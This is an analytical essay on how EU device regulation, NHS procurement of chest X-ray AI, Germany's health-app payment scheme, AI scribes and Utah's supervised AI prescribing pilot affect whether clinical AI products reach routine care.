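Most of the numbers come from manufacturers. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026), a review of the evidence, takes its certification times from a 2024 survey by the trade association MedTech Europe, which found that certification under the MDR took 19 to 22 months on average. The table gives the median time for each phase of a notified body's examination of a device's technical documents, next to the limits that Implementing Regulation 2026/977 will impose from February 2027.

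| Phase | Large companies | Small and medium-sized companies | Limit from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From application to the start of the review | 6 months | 3 months | 30 days |
| Review of the technical documents | 13.7 months | 14.3 months | 90 days |
| From a positive recommendation to the certificate | About 4 months | About 4 months | 20 days |

Notified bodies can interrupt each phase a set number of times, so the real wait can be longer than the limits. The survey and the regulation may also divide the process slightly differently. Even so, the gap is very large. The first and last phases take large companies about ten months, and neither involves examining the device, so speeding them up would not require lowering the standard of evidence.

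Companies chose whether to answer the survey by Azamatov and colleagues, and those with a bad experience had more reason to. The phases for large companies add up to about 24 months, longer than the reported average for the whole process. Medians don't have to add up exactly, but the survey doesn't explain the difference. It also gives no comparable figure for the old directives, so the 19 to 22 months can't show how much delay the MDR added.

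Better figures should be available from 2028, when every notified body will have to publish its median time from application to certificate, its median cost, and the share of its work that it finished within the limits. These figures will be self-reported, but they will cover all notified bodies and will not depend on the recollections of dissatisfied customers.

Evidence that companies now launch outside the EU first also comes from manufacturers, although academics collected it. Azamatov and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by McDermott, Folan and Stafylas, in which companies of all sizes said they increasingly seek their first approval outside the EU. This would reverse the pattern Rogers describes, in which companies brought devices to the United States after approval under Europe's more lenient old rules. The MDR is a plausible cause, but companies may also prefer a large market with higher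 prices. Researchers could check the survey answers by comparing when the same products received FDA clearance and a CE mark.

A study by Peters, also from 2026, models a possible remedy for the MDR's effect on innovation, though it is sometimes described as measuring that effect. Patents run from the date of filing, so a longer certification leaves less time to sell the product under patent. Peters estimates that up to three extra years of protection for class III devices would raise development work aimed at the EU by about 13%, or total development work by about 6% in a version of the model that includes the American market. Nobody has checked these estimates against companies' actual research spending, and few clinical AI products are in class III.

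Information about withdrawn devices comes from a wider range of sources. A study for the European Commission has surveyed notified bodies as well as companies since 2023. According to Azamatov and colleagues, it confirms that manufacturers have withdrawn products, especially older ones and those that sell in small numbers, but the published results don't show how many hospitals or patients lost access. A count of withdrawals also doesn't separate out devices that never worked well, whose removal can be good for patients.

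### Harmonisation and stricter requirements

The MDR might look like a test of whether common rules help developers, but its effects can't be divided among its parts. The total change in certification time, for example, has at least four components:

total change = common rules + stricter requirements + queues at notified bodies + everything else

If certification takes nine months longer than it used to, common rules might have saved two months while stricter requirements added six and queues added five. Or they might have added one month while companies learned the new system, with stricter requirements adding three and queues five. Both accounts add up to nine months, but the first suggests that the EU should harmonise further and the second suggests that harmonising did no good.

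Rogers could compare devices that changed class with similar ones that didn't. The MDR applied to all devices in all member states, so there is no unaffected group to compare against. Older devices had a temporary exemption, which Parliament and the Council extended until the end of 2027 or 2028. But they are a poor comparison group because they differ from new devices in many other ways, and manufacturers of both compete for the same notified bodies.

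Some partial comparisons might still work. Researchers could estimate the effect of stricter requirements by comparing software that the MDR moved into a higher class with software that stayed where it was, although some of the reclassified software also joined the queue because it needed a notified body for the first time. They could also check whether companies benefited more in countries whose national rules had been unusual. The benefit would probably be small, because a CE mark already allowed a company to sell throughout the EU under the directives. Harmonisation may therefore have helped companies in Europe less than the change from many national laws to one regulation suggests.

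The current reform will have the same problem if Parliament and the Council lower the class of some software, relax notified bodies' checks and introduce priority review for breakthrough devices in the same year, because nobody will be able to tell which change mattered. They could learn much more from the reform by starting some changes at different dates for different types of device, as the FDA has done by accident.

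### Comparing AI projects with and without a standard path

Neither these studies nor the papers that introduced the staged frameworks compare translation rates between AI projects that followed a standardised development path and those that didn't. Such a comparison would be the most direct test of the remedy, but several obstacles make it difficult.

There is no register of abandoned projects, so counting the products that reach routine care doesn't show whether the success rate has changed. Suppose 100 teams start projects in one year and 10 products reach routine care. After a new guideline appears, 12 products do. If the guideline's publicity raised the number of teams starting to 150, the success rate fell from 10% to 8%. Azamatov and colleagues make the same point about the MDR: "a device never submitted generates no data". Patents, which Rogers used, reveal some projects that never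 reach a regulator, but many software teams never apply for a patent. Public funders could fill part of the gap by asking grant holders what became of their projects after five and ten years. The 553 EU-funded projects on AI in healthcare would be a good place to start.

Teams also choose their own path. In *Stuck in translation*, an interview study on digital health, the head of a start-up said that other start-ups had recommended avoiding heavily regulated routes as far as possible. A company that takes this advice probably differs from one that hires a regulatory expert in its first month, and the difference can make a useless guideline look effective. Suppose well-funded projects succeed 20% of the time and poorly funded ones 5%, whether or not they follow the guideline. If 80 of 100 followers are well funded but only 20 of 100 non-followers are, 17% of followers and 8% of non-followers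 will succeed. Followers succeed about twice as often, although the guideline did nothing. A guideline can also look less effective than it is, if teams turn to it because their product is unusually difficult.

Comparing projects before and after a guideline avoids some of this, but the technology has improved over the same years. A team in 2026 has much better models than one in 2020 and can write software far more quickly. Differences between markets are just as hard to interpret. Azamatov and colleagues report growth of about 15–20% a year for digital health and wearables, which are lightly regulated, and 4–8% for implants, which are the most heavily regulated. They decline to attribute the gap to regulation, and young markets usually grow faster anyway because they start small.

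Results also take years to appear. *Impact of Regulatory Changes on Innovations in the Medical Device Industry* warns that changes in regulation don't always lead to immediate or direct changes in innovation. A team that adopted Higgins and Madai's framework when it came out in 2020 could still be developing its product.

Researchers are therefore tempted to count approvals, which come sooner and are easy to find. Stern measured the time to approval, and Rogers mostly counted patents and submissions. Approval is a poor measure of benefit to patients, because the evidence behind authorised AI products is thin. A guideline that helped companies write better applications could raise the number of approvals without improving the products.

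A randomised trial would solve the problem of self-selection, but it would have to be large. Suppose 5% of projects normally reach routine care and a standard path doubles that to 10%. A trial would need about 435 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, which is more than the 553 EU-funded projects could supply. The trial could be much smaller if it measured an earlier outcome, such as passing external validation. If the path raised the share of projects that pass from 40% to 55%, about 175 in each group would be enough, and the results could be ready within a few years. A large research funder could run such a trial by giving a random half of its new grant holders a framework and an adviser.

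## What stops certified products from being used

A hospital that wants to use a certified product still has to pay for it, connect it to its computer systems and fit it into the working day. Development guidelines and device law do little to help with these steps. If most good products fail at this stage, Madai and Higgins's remedy would mainly produce more certified products that hospitals don't use.

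England is a good test case because a national programme paid for its National Health Service (NHS) to buy AI software for chest scans and admitted only suppliers that met the device rules.

### Buying AI for chest scans in England

NHS England launched the AI Diagnostic Fund in July 2023. It gave £21 million to 66 of England's 124 acute trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, and the trusts chose their software through 12 regional imaging networks. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) studied ten of the networks between March and September 2024 for *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. They interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. They also followed two trusts in each of three networks.

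| Step | Planned date | Actual dates in the three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Contract signed | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 |
| First use on patients | December 2023 | September 2024, July 2024 and January 2025 |

By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the software. By June 2025, 18 months after the planned start, 43 were.

Choosing a product caused some of the delay. Each network received between four and nine bids, and some members of the selection panels doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Suppliers sent large amounts of technical documentation but rarely explained how their product would work with local systems. The ten networks chose only two of the 16 suppliers that bid. Every network then had to handle queries from losing bidders, which ranged from requests for feedback to legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to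 sign contracts for their trusts. Some appointed one trust to lead, while others left each trust to complete its own contract.

During installation, engineers often had to connect the same software again at each trust because trusts had different systems for storing and reporting scans. Many trusts would not accept safety and data protection forms written on another trust's template, and some of the committees that approved the forms met infrequently. One network had already given its trusts the same IT systems and avoided much of this work. Another used the programme to move its trusts onto a common system, which should make the next AI product easier to install but delayed this one.

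Ramsay and colleagues can't say how many weeks each problem added. Part of the delay also reflects an unrealistic plan, which allowed four months from launch to signed contracts and one more month to first use. Still, easier certification for suppliers would not have removed any of the main causes.

These obstacles slowed the software's spread but didn't stop it. Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), which introduces a podcast made with the consultancy KPMG, reports that 64 trusts now use AI in everyday care and that it supports one in three chest X-rays in England. The objection is therefore too strong if it means that certified products can't spread, though in England they did so with central funding and about three years of work. A trust that had to find the money itself might have given up.

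### Faster reports but no faster diagnosis

Products in routine use also still have to benefit patients. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on LungIMPACT, a randomised trial that tested this at five NHS trusts. The trial used qXR, a class IIb program that some NHS hospitals already had in routine use, on 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors and other primary care staff had requested. Radiologists could see the software's findings on every X-ray. On randomly chosen days, the software also alerted them to suspicious X-rays so that they could report those first.

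| Median time from X-ray | Without AI priority | With AI priority |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The software saved 13 hours in a process that took about six weeks, and patients then joined the same queue for a CT scan. In April 2025 the median wait for a chest CT in England was 15 days. Some of the same researchers had earlier tried having radiographers read the X-ray immediately and send patients with suspicious results for a CT scan that day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. A faster report seems to help only if the hospital has a scanner and staff ready for the next step.

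LungIMPACT tested the queue-jumping function and not AI as a whole, since both groups had the software's findings. Those findings might help radiologists catch cancers they would otherwise miss. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the software flagged as abnormal and the radiologist or radiographer reported as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both found something wrong. The software may have flagged something other than the cancer, though, and following up every flag would be a lot of work. Reviewers checked 26,505 X-rays on which the software and the report disagreed, and found nothing that needed action in 81% of them. (The paper's abstract gives a higher number of X-rays with actionable findings, 6,750, but that includes 1,756 that nobody reviewed. The detailed results give 4,994.)

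The second phase of the NHS evaluation also found mixed effects. In the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), three of the evaluators report that follow-up tests increased at some trusts and decreased at others, for reasons they couldn't identify. Costs were lower than just before trusts introduced the software, but the figures are rough because trusts reconstructed them afterwards and left gaps. Health improved by a negligible amount, measured in quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life.

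The government is much more positive about the software, and in June 2026 it promised £20 million to bring it to every trust by 2029. The Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) calls the technology "proven" and cites early data that radiologists now analyse scans in four days on average, compared with eight days previously "for the most complex cases". An average for all scans is naturally lower than a figure for the hardest ones, so the comparison may exaggerate the gain. It also measures only how quickly radiologists report scans, and LungIMPACT had shown three months earlier that patients can get faster reports without a faster diagnosis.

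### What hospital staff and developers say

England's programme covered one type of software in one health system. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) has a broader scope. It draws on interviews with 55 people in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland, including doctors, hospital managers, IT staff, lawyers and developers. Researchers from CAIDX, an EU-funded project involving hospitals and other organisations around the Baltic Sea, conducted the interviews between November 2023 and April 2024.

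The study's formal analysis covered only the 16 people interviewed in Rostock, Germany. Researchers at the other sites compared the results with notes from their own interviews and commented on them. The teams found participants through their own professional contacts, so AI enthusiasts were probably overrepresented. The study is a good source of explanations for why projects stall, but it can't show how common each one is.

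One explanation is that hospital managers leave doctors out of early decisions to protect their limited time. The hospital then ends up with a product that doesn't suit the people who have to use it. When companies do ask for a doctor's opinion, they often hear from a head of department or a researcher, although they also need to hear from someone who works in the emergency room.

Another problem is that legal, IT security and data protection staff can each hold up a project, but often nobody is in charge of finishing it. Purchases then depend on a motivated doctor who finds a helpful colleague in the IT department. If either of them leaves, the project may end. Interviewees said introducing a product commonly took many months and sometimes more than a year. Some had become reluctant to try new products because so many trials came to nothing.

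The hospitals in Denmark and Sweden have tried to solve this with central innovation offices that manage such projects. Goerss and colleagues report good experiences with these offices but give no measurements.

The European Commission's deployment study lists 16 challenges in four groups.

| Group | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Technology and data | Unstandardised data, outdated IT, no validation protocols, no monitoring after deployment, unexplained outputs |
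| Law and regulation | Complex rules, data security and privacy, unclear liability |
| Organisation and business | Lack of funding, little involvement of users, no assessment of added value, no strategy |
| Society and culture | Lack of trust, poor digital skills, fears about jobs and overreliance, effects on the doctor–patient relationship |

Complex rules are only one of the 16 obstacles, and a single serious obstacle can be enough to stop a product. The study's survey gives some idea of how much they matter. Of those who answered the question, 30 of 49 healthcare professionals, 16 of 26 hospital representatives and 24 of 34 developers called the lack of standardised data structures a significant challenge. These three groups have different interests, so their agreement is useful evidence. But the study invited people who already knew about AI, and respondents could call a problem significant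 without having seen it stop a product.

### Which obstacles standardisation could remove

The main obstacles fall into six types. For each, the last column of the table gives a rough judgement of how much it could help to standardise products, hospital procedures or the evidence buyers require.

| Obstacle | Example | Could standardisation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The buyer can't show a saving in its own budget | Partly |
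| Integration | Engineers connect the same product again at each hospital | Yes, a lot |
| Workflow | A fast report leads to the same wait for a CT scan | Very little |
| Local performance | A product gives more false alarms in one hospital than another | Partly |
| Liability | Nobody knows who is responsible for a missed cancer | Partly |
| Trust | Staff rely on a product too much or too little | A little |

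Getting a product paid for is difficult even when it is good value. In AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point*, the medical physicist Anna Barnes distinguishes two economic arguments. One is for England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what is worth buying and looks at health gains and value to the whole system. The other is for a hospital finance director, who needs to know which budget pays and which one saves. If software finds more cancers, for example, the radiology department pays for the licence and the extra CT scans, while any savings from earlier treatment may appear years later in another department. A common assessment could establish whether the product works, but it wouldn't move money between these budgets.

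The cost can be significant for a single hospital. Woznitza and colleagues cite a Scottish evaluation in which AI, together with extra staff and other changes, added £3.59 to the cost of each chest X-ray. A hospital that takes 50,000 a year would need about £180,000 more annually. It might also lose its supplier. One supplier in the NHS programme went bankrupt, and the trust had to stop using its software. NICE has removed another chest X-ray product, Red dot, from its recommendations because it is no longer available in the UK.

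Standardisation could help most with integration. Several people interviewed by Goerss and colleagues wanted hospitals to buy only software with documented, standard interfaces. Suppliers could then connect a product once and reuse most of the work. The standards must cover what the data mean as well as their format. Two hospitals can send files in the same format but use different codes for the same examination, so the software may skip scans it should read. Hospitals can also connect once to a shared platform and choose products from it. Goerss and colleagues mention a commercial platform called deepc, and NICE's guidance describes a government pilot of a similar idea in two NHS imaging networks.

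Hospital paperwork could be standardised for much less money. Eleven focus group participants in *Societal factors influencing the implementation of AI-driven technologies in (smart) hospitals* (de Graaf, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) wanted regulations harmonised within hospitals as well as between EU countries. The NHS experience supports their view. England already had one national data protection law, yet trusts still asked for the same information on different forms. A single safety form that every trust had to accept would have saved work without any change to device law.

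Workflow is much harder to standardise because the limit is often capacity, such as the number of CT scanners or radiologists, which documents cannot increase. The NHS programme also required staff to read each scan before looking at the software's result. This sensibly protects against overreliance, but the software then adds a step for the reader, so any time saved has to come from somewhere else.

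Local performance can vary even if the software is equally accurate everywhere. In LungIMPACT, doctors diagnosed lung cancer in about 0.7% of patients at Leicester and 0.38% at University College London Hospital. Suppose a program correctly flags 90% of X-rays from patients with cancer and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Per 1,000 patients, it would find 6.3 cancers and raise 99 false alarms at Leicester (16 per cancer found), compared with 3.4 cancers and 100 false alarms in London (29 per cancer found). The same certified product would create almost twice as much unnecessary work per cancer found in London. A standard can describe how to check local performance before buying, but hospitals still need their own data and someone to analyse them. According to the Nuffield Trust, many English trusts were poorly equipped to do this.

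Doctors also assume that somebody else has checked the products they use. A radiologist in the CAIDX study expected that "every icon that lands on my desktop" had passed a responsible person's inspection. Goerss and colleagues think certification doesn't justify this confidence, because the rules are poorly suited to AI and users must do some quality control themselves. They call the result a dangerous gap in responsibility. Shared documentation would help close this gap if it listed what the manufacturer had tested and what each hospital still had to check. The AI Act's duties for hospitals would also help, provided they continue to apply to medical devices.

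Standards can't settle every question about liability. In the NHS programme, some senior clinicians asked who would be accountable if a condition was missed, and the training didn't cover this. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, explicitly counts software as a product, so patients can claim compensation from its manufacturer if a defect harms them. Courts will still have to decide, case by case, whether a radiologist was negligent to dismiss a correct warning.

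Distrust seems to be a smaller obstacle than the surveys suggest. Most NHS staff liked the chest software once it was in use and treated it as a second pair of eyes. Using it probably raised their confidence more than a certificate could.

### How common evidence could help buyers

Supporters of the remedy can reasonably reply that buyers and payers have many of the same questions about a product, and each now asks them separately. The NHS panels had to compare up to nine sets of documents, each written in the supplier's own way. If development guidelines required every supplier to provide the same kinds of trial results, details of test patients and cost figures, a panel could compare products much faster. Payers could also announce in advance what evidence they would accept, so that companies could collect it during the trials they need anyway.

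This reply goes beyond the original proposal, because Madai and Higgins's guidelines would end at market launch and most of the problems in the NHS began after that. Frameworks such as SALIENT cover implementation in hospitals, but neither companies nor hospitals are paid to follow them.

The reply also depends on buyers using the evidence. When the NHS programme bought chest X-ray AI, NICE had already found too little evidence to recommend it for anything beyond careful evaluation. Common evidence requirements would not have changed the decision to buy, because the government wanted the software for other reasons, including long waiting lists and a shortage of radiologists. Such requirements might have made more difference to a single hospital spending its own money.

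### Germany's fast track for health apps

Germany ties payment to a standard assessment more closely than most countries do. Since 2020, its statutory health insurers have had to pay for any app in an official directory of digital health applications (DiGA) when a doctor or psychotherapist prescribes it. To get an app listed, a manufacturer must first get a CE mark and then apply to the device authority, BfArM, which has three months to decide. BfArM checks the app's data protection, security and interoperability, and whether it improves patients' health or the way they receive care.

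An app with good evidence gets a permanent listing. If the evidence is promising but incomplete, BfArM can list the app provisionally for a year, sometimes longer, and insurers pay for it while the manufacturer runs a study. The manufacturer sets the price at first, within limits, and later negotiates it with the insurers' national association. A company therefore knows what evidence it needs, when it will get a decision, and that a listing brings revenue. This is close to what Madai and Higgins hoped guidelines would provide.

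Guaranteed payment does not ensure that doctors prescribe an app or that patients keep using it. By the end of 2024, according to the association's figures, BfArM had listed 68 apps, but only 12 had enough evidence for a permanent listing from the start. Patients had activated apps about 861,000 times, at a cost to insurers of €234 million, or roughly €270 per activation. That is far more use than most clinical AI products get, but it is modest for a system that insures more than 70 million people, since the activations are spread over four years and one patient can account for several.

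The association pays for these apps, so it has an interest in stressing how few had proved their benefit. But its criticism has some force, because insurers paid for most of the apps before the evidence was complete, and some apps left the directory when that evidence didn't arrive. A provisional listing can be reasonable if the study shows whether the app has a benefit and payment ends if it doesn't.

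The scheme is more useful as a model for payment than as a test of clinical AI. Most of the apps help patients manage conditions such as depression, back pain or tinnitus, and many use little or no machine learning. Patients must use the app themselves, alone or with a clinician, so the hypothetical mammogram reader wouldn't qualify. They also install the apps on their own phones, which avoids the hospital IT that held up the NHS programme. A similar scheme for radiology software would need to pay hospitals to install and monitor it, as well as pay the manufacturer for the licence.

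### Tools that spread without a device certificate

Some AI tools have spread through healthcare much faster, often without any device certificate. AI scribes, for example, listen to a consultation and draft notes for the doctor to correct. At the Permanente Medical Group in California, 7,260 doctors used one in about 2.6 million consultations in little more than a year. In a survey by Britain's Royal College of General Practitioners, published in December 2025, 28% of family doctors said they used AI tools at work, most often for note-taking. Patients use chatbots on a far larger scale. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness.

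Regulation affects which products reach the market, but that does not show that it holds back products already certified. The European Commission's study found that 16 AI products for radiology entered the EU market in May 2021, the month the MDR took effect, and none in June or July. Companies had evidently rushed to finish under the old rules.

But scribes and chatbots differ from radiology software in other ways that would make them spread faster under any law. A doctor can open a chatbot in a browser without asking the IT department. Chatbots are free or cheap, so nobody has to justify the expense to a finance director. A scribe saves time for the person who decides to use it, whereas software that finds early cancers benefits patients but creates work for radiologists. An error in a draft note is also easier to correct than a missed tumour, at least if the doctor reads the note carefully.

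The chest X-ray programme is also evidence against the simple explanation. Its products were already certified, and the NHS still took about three years to bring them to 64 trusts. Removing the certificate requirement would not have changed those trusts' computers, forms or queues. A fairer test would compare how similar scribes spread in places that do and don't regulate them as devices. That may become possible, because NHS England's 2025 guidance treats scribes that use generative AI to summarise consultations as likely medical devices, while scribes in the United States have mostly stayed outside device regulation.

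Some of these tools have been tested. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. One scribe reduced the time doctors spent on each note by about 10% compared with the control group, and the other made no clear difference. That is better evidence than most authorised radiology products have, but it concerns doctors' time rather than patients' health. There is much less evidence on what happens when patients follow a chatbot's advice at home, where no clinician checks the answer and no hospital records the result.

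Fast adoption is therefore a reason to make certified products as easy to install as a scribe and to give some of the benefit to the staff who have to use them, but it is a poor argument for dropping device rules.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

The US state of Utah is trying another way to collect evidence, in which an AI system is supervised closely at first and less as it treats more patients. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot that began on 5 October 2026. An AI system from the company Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

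| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

The number of patients in each stage limits what that stage can show. If physicians find no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. After 500 patients without a serious error, the limit falls to 0.6%. That might be good enough for a skin cream, but one error in every 170 prescriptions would be far too many for a drug that can kill a patient, so the same steps would need thousands of patients before supervision could be relaxed.

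This approach suits an AI that acts alone better than a conventional trial of a frozen product does, because the people running the pilot can stop or slow it at each stage. It also produces evidence from ordinary patients at little extra cost. However, a physician's review of a prescription can show whether it was reasonable but can't show whether the acne improved or whether a visit would have revealed a different condition. Utah could find that out by following up the patients and offering a random group an ordinary appointment instead.
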